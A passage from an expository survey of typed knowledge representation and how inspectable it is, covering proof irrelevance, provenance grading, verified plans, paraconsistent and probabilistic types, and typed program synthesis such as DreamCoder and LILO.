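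If either check fails, the state doesn't change. An operation that subtracted the money from A without adding it to B would fail, because the total would fall from 1,500 to 1,300. But an operation that moved 400 euros instead of 200 would pass, because the total would still be 1,500. The proof guarantees only the stated postcondition, so an inspector needs to ask whether that condition covers everything the operation should do.

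KOS-TL uses a closed-world reading, which Peng sensibly justifies by noting that a missing record can itself be a violation in compliance work. A system that treated the record as merely unknown would be of little use there. But a record can also be missing because it is late. In one of Peng's examples, a quality report reaches the system before a delayed message about a machine fault. The system can't yet prove that a fault occurred, so it queues the report and tries again when the message arrives. But elsewhere, Peng has the system immediately discard any signal for which it can't construct a proof. The design needs a way to distinguish late evidence from evidence that will never arrive.

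### What an auditor loses when proofs disappear

Proofs take up space and time, so KOS-TL adopts proof irrelevance, the principle that any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal. Once the type checker has accepted a proof, the system can erase its details and keep only the fact that a proof existed. Lean follows the same principle, which is convenient in mathematics because people often care only whether a theorem holds.

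Erasing a proof does little harm if an auditor can reconstruct it. Anyone who has the number 25 and the two limits can check that 25 lies between them. But nobody can calculate that a reading was in Celsius or that the bank verified a customer's identity, so the auditor needs to know who declared it and on what basis. If FatherOf were a proposition in KOS-TL, the birth certificate and the DNA test would count as the same proof.

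Other parts of KOS-TL appear to depend on stored proofs. To trace the cause of an abnormal temperature reading, the system inspects the proof attached to it. After a crash, it restores its knowledge by rechecking stored proof terms. The records of past events might also preserve what an auditor needs, because each event includes the proof of its precondition. These features are compatible with erasure only if it leaves a stored copy of the proofs. Peng also describes replaying the original signals after a failure. This could reconstruct the proofs if the system had saved the rules and sensor information it originally used.

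Peng argues for KOS-TL with theorems and worked examples. The theorems cover questions such as whether type checking always ends and whether the same event always produces the same new state, but not whether auditors can find what they need.

### A database that keeps its evidence

Eigenius is an open-source database for scientific knowledge with its own dependent type theory. It rejects the proof irrelevance built into Lean, which treats any two proofs of the same proposition as interchangeable. Will, Brown and Fuchs (2026) argue that doing so "would erase provenance", since the database is meant to show what supports each claim. Users can add proof irrelevance as an axiom, but the type checker does not apply it automatically.

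Eigenius also deals directly with the problem of witnesses that are only labels. It assigns each claim one of four grades:

- *Declared* claims rest on somebody's authority, as in the choice of a threshold for statistical significance.
- *Observed* claims come from an outside source such as an instrument.
- *Derived* claims result from a typed computation on other supported claims.
- *Verified* claims have a formal proof that the database has checked again.

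A justification that cites a source missing from the database fails the type check. A cited source may still be a faulty instrument, but an inspector can at least see that the conclusion depends on an instrument rather than a theorem. Eigenius uses nanoda for verified claims, an independent Lean checker that once accepted an invalid proof.

Will and colleagues tested the database on a 2019 *Nature* study of WRN, an enzyme that certain cancer cells need to survive. All 52 derived conclusions held when they recalculated them from the original data. They found four discrepancies between the article's text and its data. In one case, the sample size was 51 instead of 54, because three rows had missing values. In another, the original analysis had treated related measurements as independent, and correcting this changed the p-value by thirteen orders of magnitude.

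It isn't clear how much of this success is due to types. A statistician who reran the analysis with ordinary scripts could have found the same errors. The typed database adds a permanent link from each conclusion to its data and requires a separate entry for every assumption that connects the two. The prose argument that ties the study's steps together remains outside the database. Will and colleagues ran the evaluation themselves and measured recomputation and speed, not whether other scientists could follow the result.

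In a separate test, the database imported 9.19 million entries from an English lexicon and a medical lexicon. It checked about 5,200 entries per second on one processor core, so the whole import would take roughly half an hour. Type checking at this scale is therefore practical, at least for simple entries.

### Plans with proofs

A knowledge base can also describe what a system will do. An AI planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. *Actions You Can Handle* (Hill, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) translates such plans into the proof assistant Agda. It starts from PDDL, a standard language in which users describe the objects, the possible actions and the goal.

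In their example, there are three taxis, three people and three locations. Taxi 1 and person 1 start at location 1, and the others start at the locations that match their numbers. The goal is to have taxi 1 at location 2, person 1 at location 3 and person 3 at location 1. The planner produces three actions:

1. Taxi 3 drives person 3 from location 3 to location 1.
2. Taxi 1 drives from location 1 to location 2 without a passenger.
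3. Taxi 3 drives person 1 from location 1 to location 3.

The Agda encoding represents a situation as a list of true statements, such as "taxi 1 is at location 1". Each action has preconditions and effects. For example, taxi 3 can pick up person 3 only if both are at the same location. The trip deletes two statements about where they were and adds two about where they are now.

A proof that a plan is valid is a term of a type that mentions the plan, the starting situation and the goal. Two rules determine what counts as a proof. An empty plan is valid if the current situation already satisfies the goal. A longer plan is valid if the situation satisfies the preconditions of its first action and the rest of the plan is valid in the resulting situation. In the taxi plan, the third action works only because the first has already brought taxi 3 to location 1, so no proof would exist if the two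 were swapped. A program constructs these proofs, and an earlier theorem by the same group guarantees that carrying out a valid plan in the model leads to a situation that satisfies the goal.

Hill and colleagues then add conditions that the planner did not consider. One is that a taxi must never start a trip without enough fuel. They give the function that carries out an action this type, for any n:

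```
Action → World × Fuel (n + 1) → World × Fuel n
```

Each action therefore uses exactly one unit of fuel. The taxi plan finishes with three units, but with two, the program stops before the third action and returns an error that includes the action and the situation at that point.

The other condition is that the plan must distribute trips fairly among male drivers, female drivers and drivers of other genders. The program can carry out an action only with a proof that the action meets this condition. If the condition fails, the error contains a proof of the failure, which helps an inspector by showing exactly which action caused the problem and what the trip counts were.

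These guarantees depend on several assumptions. The model uses a closed-world reading, so a taxi not listed at a location is assumed not to be there. Anything an action's description doesn't mention is assumed to stay the same. All taxis share one fuel supply, and every action uses one unit, although Hill and colleagues acknowledge that roadworks could make a real trip use more. They suggest that a realistic system would measure the fuel level as it ran. The types also don't connect the number of trips to the actions, so the fairness guarantee relies on a separate function to count trips correctly.

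The definition of fairness requires each gender's share of trips to reach a lower bound. This bound is the gender's share of drivers, reduced by that share divided by a number called the margin. If one of three drivers is a woman, women make up 33 per cent of the drivers after rounding down. With a margin of 5, women must receive at least 27 per cent of the trips. With a margin of 1, the lower bound is 0, so a plan that gave them no trips would pass. A larger margin therefore allows less deviation, despite its name. The condition also takes effect only when the total reaches ten trips per driver, so it doesn't apply to the taxi plan, which has two trips with passengers.

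Hill and colleagues demonstrate their method on these small examples. They set up the taxi problem by hand, although an earlier version of their system automated this. They don't yet have a procedure for repairing a plan that fails. Their proofs also cover only the finished plan, not the search that produced it. An inspector can verify that taxi 3 will bring person 1 to location 3, but can't learn from the proof why the planner chose taxi 3 when taxi 1 was already at person 1's location. Hill and colleagues mention a different method for such questions, in which the user forces the planner to choose another action and compares the two plans.

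## Typed knowledge that is uncertain or contradictory

The knowledge bases described so far mostly contain facts that somebody has accepted as true. A machine that gathers knowledge from many records or sensors will also pick up doubtful and conflicting entries, and ordinary type theory handles conflict badly.

### How one contradiction spreads

Suppose a bank imports data from two registers. The first contains a proof that the bank has verified Ana's identity, and the second contains a refutation of the same claim:

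```
a : Verified ana
f : Verified ana → ∅
```

Then f a has type ∅, and the rule for the empty type, here called abort, gives a term abort (f a) of any type P. Terms of this form prove both that Bruno owes 9 million euros and that he doesn't. The type checker still rejects malformed claims, such as that the number 3,000 owes Ana, but every well-formed claim can now be both proved and disproved.

An auditor can trace each of these proofs back to its sources, but the proof about Bruno's debts leads only to two entries about Ana's identity, which don't explain those debts.

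A program could discard every proof that uses abort, but a single contradiction would still let it refute every statement in the knowledge base. The function λb. f a ignores its argument and returns a term of ∅, so it has type B → ∅ for any proposition B.

The bank could store reports instead of facts. "Register 1 reports that the bank verified Ana" and "Register 2 reports that it did not" are compatible, and ordinary type theory can represent both. But the bank still has to decide whether to lend to Ana, so it needs some way to weigh the reports. A rule that turned every report into a fact would bring the contradiction back.

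### Evidence for and evidence against

In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not make everything provable. In *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation*, Goertzel (2021) proposes such a logic for OpenCog, a long-running project to build artificial general intelligence. He takes it from the computer scientist Anna Patterson, who built on a stricter idea of refutation that David Nelson published in 1949. Nelson's idea is that refuting a claim requires a specific counterexample. To refute the claim that all of a bank's customers repay on time, for example, one has to produce a customer who paid late.

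Evidence for a claim and evidence against it are then separate things, and a claim can have either, both or neither. Goertzel writes the four cases as pairs, with 1 in the first place if there is evidence for the claim and 1 in the second if there is evidence against it:

| Truth value | Pair |
|---|---|
| True | (1, 0) |
| False | (0, 1) |
| Neither | (0, 0) |
| Both | (1, 1) |

Three rules determine the values of compound statements:

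```
not (x, x′)          =  (x′, x)
(x, x′) and (y, y′)  =  (x and y,  x′ or y′)
(x, x′) or  (y, y′)  =  (x or y,   x′ and y′)
```

There is evidence for "A and B" if there is evidence for both A and B, and evidence against it if there is evidence against at least one of them.

In the bank's case, "the bank verified Ana" has the value Both, or (1, 1). Negation swaps the two numbers, so the statement's negation is also Both, and so is the conjunction of the two. A statement counts as derivable if its first number is 1, so the contradiction about Ana is derivable. The claim about Bruno's debt still gets its value from its own evidence. If that value is (0, 1), the claim remains underivable, because Patterson dropped the axiom that lets a contradiction imply any other statement.

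Goertzel later gives a second definition of negation, which subtracts the pair from (1, 1). The two definitions agree on True and False, but the second turns Neither into Both. Only the first makes sense for a knowledge base, because under the second, if the bank had no information about Ana, it would have evidence both for and against the claim that it had not verified her.

### From four values to probabilities

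The value Both doesn't indicate which side has the better evidence. To compare the two sides, Goertzel looks at a claim across many situations. Let N be the number of situations, n⁺ the number with evidence for the claim and n⁻ the number with evidence against it. The average truth value is (n⁺/N, n⁻/N). From the same counts he obtains the two numbers that OpenCog's probabilistic logic attaches to a claim:

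```
strength    s = n⁺ / (n⁺ + n⁻)
confidence  c = n / (n + k),   where n = n⁺ + n⁻
```

The constant k determines how much evidence the system needs before it becomes confident.

His example is whether a given temperature counts as high, which depends on the season and the recent weather. Suppose that the temperature is clearly high in three situations out of five, clearly not high in one, and on the borderline in one. A borderline case has the value Both, so it counts on each side:

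1. The evidence for "high" is n⁺ = 3 + 1 = 4.
2. The evidence against it is n⁻ = 1 + 1 = 2.
3. The average truth value is (4/5, 2/5), or (0.8, 0.4).
4. The strength is 4/6, or about 0.67.
5. If k is 10, the confidence is 6/16, or about 0.38.

With fifty situations in the same proportions, the strength would stay the same and the confidence would rise to 60/70, or about 0.86.

For these proportions, Goertzel gives 0.33 and 0.77 as the shares of evidence for and against, which don't add up to 1. The correct shares are 0.67 and 0.33. In another example he gives 0.64 and 0.36, but his definitions yield 0.43 and 0.57. These errors don't affect the method, but they would mislead anyone who tried to learn it from the examples.

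A more serious problem for inspection is that averaging discards information. Goertzel describes two temperatures that both have a strength of 0.5. One is borderline in every situation. The other is borderline in a third of the situations, clearly high in another third and clearly not high in the rest. Two situations for the first temperature contain as much evidence as three for the second, so in that case their confidence is equal too. A bank auditor would want to tell such cases apart, because registers that contradict each other every day need repair, whereas registers that mostly agree but show a customer's circumstances changing may be working properly. The system would have to keep the individual truth values as well as the summary.

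The auditor would also need to know where the situations came from, because a strength of 0.67 may depend partly on events that never happened. An AI system has only its own experience, so Goertzel suggests that it create more situations by leaving out randomly chosen memories, rearranging events in time or space, or assuming something false and inferring what it would then have observed.

Combining two claims is also difficult because a dependence between them can be hard to detect. OpenCog's logic multiplies their strengths if the evidence for them is independent. Goertzel imagines two claims linked so that either each is true or false, or each has the value Both or Neither. If all the permitted combinations are equally likely, knowing whether there is evidence for one claim doesn't help predict whether there is evidence for the other, and the same is true of evidence against them. But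 anyone who learns that the first claim has the value Both can rule out True and False for the second. Testing the two kinds of evidence separately would miss this connection, which could easily arise if both claims came from the same faulty register.

### Types with a probability

Goertzel carries the four truth values over to type theory by allowing each type up to two computations, which he calls traces. A positive trace constructs a term of the type, and a negative trace constructs a proof that the type is empty. A type with both traces has the value Both, and a type with neither has the value Neither.

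Goertzel admits that he has not worked out all the formal details, and the definition of the negative trace is a crucial one. He describes it as a proof that a term of the type would yield a term of the empty type. This is the ordinary refutation f from the bank example, so applying it to the positive trace would again give a term of ∅. To prevent this, the system would have to stop the two traces from interacting, or the negative trace would have to be a counterexample in Patterson's sense. Patterson designed a programming calculus that contains both kinds of trace, but Goertzel only sketches how to extend it to dependent types.

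To represent probabilities, Goertzel borrows an operation from Jonathan Warrell. For a type τ and a number ρ between 0 and 1, random_ρ(τ) yields "τ true" with probability ρ and "τ false" with probability 1 − ρ. Goertzel adds an operation that takes observations into account. Suppose two independent faults each have a probability of 0.1, and the system learns that at least one has occurred. Before the observation, the probability of at least one fault was 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, so the probability of the first fault is now 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53.

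To connect this to the four truth values, the system repeatedly picks a situation at random and runs the positive and negative traces for it. The averages then play the same role for types that strength plays for statements.

When a type checker compares Vec (1 + 1) with Vec 2, it computes 1 + 1 and always gets the same answer. If a type contains a weighted coin flip, a comparison may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so the checker can report at most how often the comparison succeeds. Goertzel supports this with definitions and small worked examples, and describes the investigation as early.

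### Why MeTTa makes types optional

OpenCog stores its knowledge in a metagraph, a network in which links can connect other links as well as nodes. Several AI methods, including logical inference, program learning and neural networks, are meant to work on this store. Goertzel (2020) explains in *What Kind of Programming Language Best Suits Integrative AGI?* why a single type system would not suit them all. Logical inference might use a restricted form of dependent types for which type checking always ends, but those restrictions might be too tight for program learning.

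His solution is gradual typing, in which some entries belong to one type system, some to another and some to none. Both methods can use the untyped entries. If program learning produces a program that the system needs to reason about, another component must translate it from one type system into the other. Some equations will hold in only one type system, so the store as a whole may be inconsistent even if each type system is consistent by itself. The design therefore includes paraconsistent logic from the start, to handle contradictions that can arise between the type systems even when the facts are consistent.

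A gradual type checker treats the unknown type as compatible with every other type. It does not chain these compatibilities together. If it did, a number would be compatible with text, because both are compatible with the unknown type. Tanter (2025), in *Gradual Typing*, notes that the many languages that combine checks before and during a run differ widely in what they guarantee. Knowing that a language is gradually typed therefore gives little indication of which mistakes it will catch.

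OpenCog's redesigned system is called Hyperon, and its programming language is MeTTa, short for Meta Type Talk. According to *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), MeTTa has no types at its core, only rules that rewrite parts of the metagraph. Types are further pieces of the metagraph that users attach to nodes and links. In the plan described in *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021), people would do most of their programming in specialised languages built on this core, each with its own types. Dependent and probabilistic types are possible in principle, but in 2023 the project had still not worked out how to check such elaborate types efficiently.

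The AGI Manual's *Types and Pattern Matching*, an online guide, gives an idea of what MeTTa checks in practice. A user can write

```
(: Socrates Human)
```

to declare that Socrates is human, or can leave out types altogether. MeTTa checks types while the program runs. If a rule requires a number and receives a piece of text, the rule does not match.

If MeTTa works this way, an error can easily stay hidden. Suppose someone records one of Ana's debts as the text "three thousand". A rule that adds up her numerical debts would skip this entry, and her total would be too low, with no error reported. MeTTa would never check an entry that no rule used. A proof assistant, by contrast, would reject the badly typed entry when the user tried to add it.

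In his 2021 paper, Goertzel considers how an interpreter should handle a type that isn't known precisely. Suppose a customer is either a person or a company, and a rule applies only to people. A cautious interpreter would not apply the rule until the customer's type was known. Goertzel prefers one that can explore both possibilities, keep track of the conflicting conclusions and make a practical decision if necessary. But he assigns the value Both to the statement that the rule applies. This seems wrong, because nobody has shown that the customer is a person or that it is a company. The value Neither would be a better description, since an inspector who saw Both would look for two conflicting records and find none.

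### When the world adds a new person

Potapov and Bogdanov, two researchers on the OpenCog redesign, have also questioned whether dependent types are enough. *Univalent Foundations of AGI are (not) All You Need* (2021) discusses homotopy type theory, which extends Martin-Löf's theory with a richer treatment of equality. They like it as a basis for an AI system's internal language because it represents objects, propositions and reasoning uniformly. Their objection concerns how such a system could learn about the outside world.

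One example is the argument that all humans are mortal, Socrates is human, and so Socrates is mortal. One way to formalise it is to define Human by listing its members, such as Socrates and Plato. Adding a new person then requires changing the definition, but type theory has no operation for changing an existing type.

The obvious alternative is to let any name produce a human:

```
HumanName  : Πs:String. Human s
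MortalName : Πs:String. Mortal s
```

The system no longer needs a new definition for each person, but it now treats every string of letters as the name of an existing human, even if nobody has that name. The proof that all humans are mortal becomes trivial, because it only replaces HumanName with MortalName. Potapov and Bogdanov point out that this makes human mortality true by definition, when the system ought to learn it from evidence. They would have the system test the rule before adding it.

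A third option is to include "every human is mortal" as one of the ways to construct a proof of mortality. The argument about Socrates then works, but the general claim is an assumption that the type checker cannot test.

A similar problem arises when the system learns that two entries refer to the same person. In one of their examples, it has an entry for someone called Jonny and later learns that he is John, who already has an entry. They would let the system add the equation Jonny = John. But if an inductive definition lists Jonny and John separately, as in the family example in Coq, the equation would contradict an existing proof that they differ. Declaring people as constants would avoid this, but the system could then no longer prove that two people are different just because they have separate entries.

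Potapov and Bogdanov conclude that an AGI system needs "grounded" types, whose members come from sensors or other outside sources. It also needs operations that change types in ways it can't prove correct in advance. They compare such changes to scientific hypotheses, which people adopt provisionally and test against experience. If they are right, a type checker could confirm that a revised set of types is well-formed, but not that the revision was a good idea.

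### A classifier inside a typed record

Type Theory with Records connects types to perception more directly. Robin Cooper developed it to study meaning in natural language, and later worked with Simon Dobnik, Shalom Lappin and Staffan Larsson on a probabilistic version. Both versions use dependent record types, as do the Coq queries in the family example. In the original theory, a situation either belongs to a type or doesn't, while the probabilistic version gives the judgement that it belongs a probability between 0 and 1. A classifier trained on examples can supply this probability.

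Suppose that a household robot looks at a kitchen and considers whether there is a cup on a table. A simplified record type for this situation is

```
CupOnTable = [ x       : Object
               y       : Object
               c_cup   : Cup x
               c_table : Table y
               c_on    : On x y ]
```

The robot's camera software finds two objects, object 14 and object 3. One classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that object 14 is a cup. If it is, the probability that object 3 is a table is 0.95, and if both judgements are right, the probability that object 14 is on object 3 is 0.8. The probability that the situation has type CupOnTable is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 0.68.

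The record identifies the two objects and lists the three judgements, so a person inspecting it can see that the robot is least sure about the position of the cup. If the robot has mistaken a stool for a table, the inspector can find the exact field where the error occurred. The inspector can also check the multiplication and see which later conclusions used the field c_on.

The record does not show why the first classifier returned 0.9. If the classifier is a neural network, its answer comes from thousands or millions of weights. It may respond to the object's shape, or to a saucer that appeared next to most of the cups in its training pictures. Further training could change which objects count as cups without changing the record type. This opacity comes from the choice of classifier, not from the type theory. If the robot decided whether one object was on another by comparing their heights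 and positions, the inspector could read that rule too.

A single probability also contains less information than Goertzel's pairs. A value of 0.5 for Cup x may mean that the camera saw almost nothing, or that one clear view suggested a cup and another suggested a bowl. The robot should probably look again in the first case, but in the second it may need a better definition of a cup.

### What remains of the guarantee

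With graded judgements, types can still determine which statements make sense. In the robot's language, On takes two objects, so a checker can reject the claim that a cup is on the number 7, whatever probability a classifier assigns to it. Types also make explicit how a conclusion is built and which judgements it depends on. An uncertain conclusion can therefore still be traced to its evidence, provided that the system keeps the individual judgements and their sources. When evidence conflicts, the rules of the logic must also prevent the contradiction from proving unrelated claims. Goertzel's proposal does this for simple statements, but his extension to dependent types is unfinished.

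When judgements are uncertain, a successful type check shows only that they fit together correctly, not that the conclusion follows from accepted facts. Accepting every judgement above some threshold, such as 0.9, as an ordinary witness does not restore the usual guarantee. If a proof needs twenty independent judgements to hold, each with a probability of 0.95, the probability that all twenty are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The type checker would accept the proof even though at least one of its premises is probably false.

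## Learning typed concepts and programs from data

People chose the types and wrote most of the entries in the knowledge bases described so far. Typed knowledge can show what a machine has learned only if the machine produces the typed structures from data and people can read them.

The most developed methods come from program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits a set of examples. For instance, it might find a program that sorts lists from examples that pair the input [3, 1, 2] with the output [1, 2, 3], and [9, 4] with [4, 9]. The learned knowledge is then a program in a typed language.

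### How types narrow a search

Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, use a typed drawing language based on Logo, in which programs move a pen called the turtle across a page. A cut-down version with shorter names is enough for an example:

```
zero_line, tiny_line, unit_line     : Length
zero_angle, tiny_angle, unit_angle  : Angle
1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9           : ℕ
t                                   : Turtle
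divide : Angle → ℕ → Angle
move   : Length → Angle → Turtle → Turtle
```

The constant t is the turtle's current position and direction, and unit_angle is a full turn. The function move draws a line and then turns the turtle. Suppose the task is to draw a line of unit length and turn by a quarter circle. The solution has six symbols:

```
move unit_line (divide unit_angle 4) t
```

How many candidates of this length does a search have to consider?

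1. The language has 18 symbols, so there are 18⁶ = 34,012,224 sequences of six.
2. In most of them, a function has the wrong number of arguments. Giving move exactly three arguments and divide exactly two leaves five possible arrangements with four constants each. There are 16 constants, so 5 × 16⁴ = 327,680 candidates remain.
3. The result must have type Turtle, so move has to come first. It needs one of three lengths, one of three angles divided by one of nine numbers, and t. That leaves 3 × 3 × 9 × 1 = 81 candidates.

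Types alone reduce the number of candidates by a factor of about 4,000. A type-directed search starts from the required type and fills each gap only with expressions that fit, so it never constructs the expressions that types rule out.

Types don't identify the right program, though, so the computer still has to run the candidates and compare their drawings with the target. Of the 81 candidates, 27 pointlessly divide the zero angle by something. Longer programs also remain a problem. Drawing an octagon without a loop takes eight moves, and if each has 81 options, there are 81⁸ candidates, or about 1.9 quadrillion.

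### A system that extends its own language

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong et al., 2020) describes a system that shortens long programs by inventing new functions. The system writes its programs in a typed λ-calculus with type variables. The function map, which applies another function to every item of a list, has type (A → B) → List A → List B for any types A and B. These types can't mention values. A function that sorts a list of numbers and one that reverses it both have type List ℕ → List ℕ, so the type checker would accept either in place of the other.

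DreamCoder repeats a cycle of three steps:

1. *Search.* A neural network looks at a task's examples and estimates which functions are likely to be useful. The system tries programs in the order of these estimates and keeps up to five solutions. It prefers solutions that are short in its current language.
2. *Compression.* The system rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms and looks for fragments that recur. It turns a fragment into a new library function if this reduces the length of the library plus the length of all the solutions written with it.
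3. *Training the guide.* The network learns from solved tasks and from invented ones. To invent a task, the system writes a random program with its current library and runs it. It then solves the task and trains the network to predict the solution.

Suppose ten programs in the drawing language contain the fragment `divide unit_angle 4`, which takes up 30 symbols in total. A library entry called `quarter_turn` would take three symbols to define and one for each use, or 13 in total. (DreamCoder measures length by probabilities, but the idea is the same.) The earlier task also becomes easier, since `move unit_line quarter_turn t` is one of only 12 well-typed programs with four symbols. But every new entry adds an option at later steps of the search. The neural network compensates by ruling out unlikely options.

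The system has to rewrite programs because the patterns they share may be hidden. In one experiment, it had one program that doubled every number in a list and another that subtracted one from every number. After rewriting, both contained the pattern that programmers call map. Ellis and colleagues developed a data structure that compactly represents all of the about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the programs.

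### A learned function

Ellis and colleagues also gave DreamCoder 20 basic programming tasks and only a few operations from the 1959 version of the language Lisp, plus an operation Y for recursion. In this starting language, the length of a list A is

```
(Y A (λ (v w) (if (nil? w) 0 (+ 1 (v (cdr w))))))
```

The expression returns 0 if the list is empty and otherwise adds 1 to the length of the rest. Once the system has a library function for length, it can use a single call instead. Another learned function counts from one number to another:

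```
count_to(f,x,y) = (unfold x (λ (u) (f u 1)) (λ (z) z) (= y))
```

The function unfold, also learned, builds a list step by step. Here it starts at x, finds each new number by applying f to the current number and 1, and stops when it reaches y. With + for f, 0 for x and 3 for y, it returns the list 0, 1, 2.

A programmer can work this out in a minute or two, partly because the names are helpful. Grand and colleagues point out that compression tools typically don't provide such names, and that deciphering DreamCoder's libraries takes knowledge of both the domain and the λ-calculus.

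### What DreamCoder learned

DreamCoder built about 20 new functions when it was run on 218 list problems, half of them for training. It first learned to filter a list, then to find its largest item, then its nth largest, and finally to sort it. Its sorting program has five function calls, whereas the same program in the starting language has 32. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the longer version would take more than 10⁷² years.

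DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent of the text editing problems from a 2017 competition within ten minutes before learning, and 79.6 per cent after. Given numerical data for 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, it learned 93 per cent of them, building functions for adding and multiplying vectors in the process. It also solved nearly all the drawing and tower-building tasks, while no alternative solved more than 60 per cent. The alternatives included a type-directed search that tried up to 400 million programs per task, so types alone were not enough to match DreamCoder.

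These results show that a machine can learn typed programs from data in small, tidy domains. The system learned new functions but no new types; Ellis and colleagues supplied the types and the basic operations. To discover that customers and loans are different kinds of thing, the system would also have to invent types.

The programs are faithful in an important respect, because the system produces its answers by running them. The neural network affects only which programs the system finds. An inspector can therefore check how a program sorts a list without understanding the network, but can't learn from the program why the system tried it before other programs.

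The evidence for readability is weaker. Ellis and colleagues say the sorting program reads naturally as a request for the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and they found recognisable routines for polygons and spirals in the drawing library. But they are experts who inspected their own system, and they did not test whether other people could read the programs or library.

### Adding names with a language model

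LILO, the system that Grand and colleagues built in 2023, tries to make such libraries readable. It works as follows:

1. A language model receives the available functions with their types, some solved tasks and an English description of a new task. It writes several programs, and LILO keeps those that pass the type checks and produce the right outputs.
2. A search like DreamCoder's looks for solutions that the language model missed.
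3. A program called Stitch compresses the solutions into up to ten new functions, which it labels with numbers, such as fn_42.
4. A language model sees each function with examples of its use and writes a name and a description.

In the text editing tasks, fn_42 was a pattern that matched a, e, i, o or u, and the language model named it vowel_regex. A brute-force search for this pattern might have to consider 26⁵ combinations of letters, nearly 12 million. The language model could already identify vowels, so some of the knowledge in LILO's library came from the model's training rather than from the tasks.

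Grand and colleagues tested the effect of names in versions of LILO without the search in step 2. The table gives the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs:

| Tasks | Language model without a library | Library with numbered functions | Library with names and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 76.1 | 53.2 | 62.9 |
| Questions about scenes | 88.7 | 85.8 | 88.0 |
| Drawing | 32.1 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

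Numbered functions made the language model worse at all three kinds of task. In text editing, the average loss was 22.9 points (Grand and colleagues report 30.6, which compares the best runs), and names recovered some of it. Names also produced a small gain on scenes, but this means little because the standard deviation between runs was more than 8 points.

The complete system averaged higher, at 77.1, 96.8 and 49.0 per cent. But a language model combined with search and no library reached 76.6, 96.4 and 37.8. The library showed a sizeable advantage only on drawing, where LILO's scores had a standard deviation of 22 points.

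The language models in this experiment are long out of date, so newer ones might use unnamed functions more successfully. The scores measure how well a language model can use the library, not how well people can read it or whether names help them understand a program.

### Wrong descriptions of well-typed functions

Grand and colleagues found several unclear or incorrect descriptions. One function draws polygons whose sides are two units long. The language model named it double_length_loop_move_rotate and wrote that the side length doubles at each step, but the length stays the same. Because the model documents the functions in sequence, it sometimes repeated a phrase from one function's description in another's, where it no longer applied.

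The library for questions about scenes has a different kind of mistake. LILO prints one entry as

```
(fn_60) filter_objects_by_material :: list(tclevrobject) -> list(tclevrobject)
(λ (filter_by_material clevr_metal $0))
```

where :: introduces the type and $0 is the function's argument. According to the description, the function returns the objects that have "the specified material". But it always returns metal objects. The type offers a clue, because the function takes a list and nothing else, so a user has no way to specify a material. The type can't reveal which material it is, though. The function that picks out rubber objects has the same type.

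A more serious error affects colours. The library has two functions that supposedly return the objects of a given colour, filter_by_color and filter_objects_by_color. They have the same type and the same description, word for word. Suppose that a scene contains a blue sphere and a green cube, and a user asks for the red objects. The function filter_by_color correctly returns an empty list, but filter_objects_by_color works like this:

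1. It starts with a copy of the whole list: blue sphere, green cube.
2. It takes the blue sphere and puts it in place of everything in the copy that isn't red. The copy is now blue sphere, blue sphere.
3. It does the same with the green cube and returns green cube, green cube.

If the function processed the objects in the opposite order, it would return blue spheres, which would be no better. When the scene contains something red, the function fills the list with red objects, which may be why training did not remove the fault. filter_by_size has the same fault, and the functions for small and large objects both rely on it.

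A reader can find this error because the library is code, which is an advantage over neural network weights. But finding it requires carefully reading one line with five nested functions. Neither the type nor the description helps, and a reader who trusted the description would have no reason to check the code.

### Later work on learned libraries

*Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) applies DreamCoder's cycle of search and compression to a new kind of knowledge, basic concepts for describing events. DreamCoder first finds solutions and then looks for functions that shorten them, so its library depends on which solutions it happened to find. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) instead looks directly for a language in which every task has a solution. It proves that, for certain versions of this problem, an algorithm can always decide whether such a language exists.

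Other systems learn mathematical lemmas. *VeriBase* (2026), a paper on theorem libraries for checking software, describes two: LEGO-Prover, which stores verified lemmas and reuses them in later proofs, and DreamProver, which finds reusable lemmas with a cycle like DreamCoder's. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) disputes how well this works, using LEGO-Prover as its case study.

Lemmas could supply information that simple types leave out. The type List ℕ → List ℕ does not specify whether a function sorts its input, but a verified theorem could establish that the output is always in order. An inspector could then read the theorem instead of the code, but would have to notice that it does not prove the function sorts, since a function that always returns the empty list also satisfies it.

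A short library may also not suit people best. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) compares people's libraries with those from models. It cites earlier research in which DreamCoder's kind of compression only partly explained which abstractions people reuse. To match people's behaviour, the earlier researchers also had to assume other preferences, such as one for efficient movements.

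### Retracing Einstein's path to relative time

*How are scientific concepts birthed?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Computational Creativity, applies typed program synthesis to scientific concepts. Its example is how Einstein might have concluded that time is relative.

In 1895, the physicist Hendrik Lorentz used a quantity called local time, t′ = t − ux/c², where u is a velocity, x a position and c the speed of light. He considered it a mathematical device without physical meaning. It helped him to explain stellar aberration, a small shift in the apparent positions of stars due to the Earth's motion. The paper treats properties of concepts as types and reconstructs Einstein's reasoning in eight steps, which come down to the following:

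1. Lorentz's view of local time becomes the judgement t′ : art, where art is the type of artificial constructs.
2. Using local time, Lorentz's theory gives a formula for the light wave that reaches the Earth. One rule of the system lets a type pass from a concept to anything calculated from it, so the formula also has type art.
3. Astronomers observe this wave, so the formula for the observed wave has type emp, for empirical.
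4. The two formulas are equal. A second rule therefore gives the formula both types, written art ∩ emp.
5. A third rule passes types backwards, from the result of a calculation to its starting point. Local time therefore has type art ∩ emp.

On this account, Einstein saw that local time was at least partly real. Since it depends on velocity, he concluded that time itself could be relative.

Unlike ordinary typing rules, these rules can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Combined, they imply that if x has type A, y has type B and some function maps x to y, then x has both types. For example, −3 is negative, 9 is positive and squaring maps −3 to 9, so the combined rule makes −3 both negative and positive. The rules are best understood as ways to generate hypotheses, and the paper relates them to an account of discovery in which new ideas are plausible but fallible. A derivation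 that follows them is easy to trace, but its conclusion may still be false.

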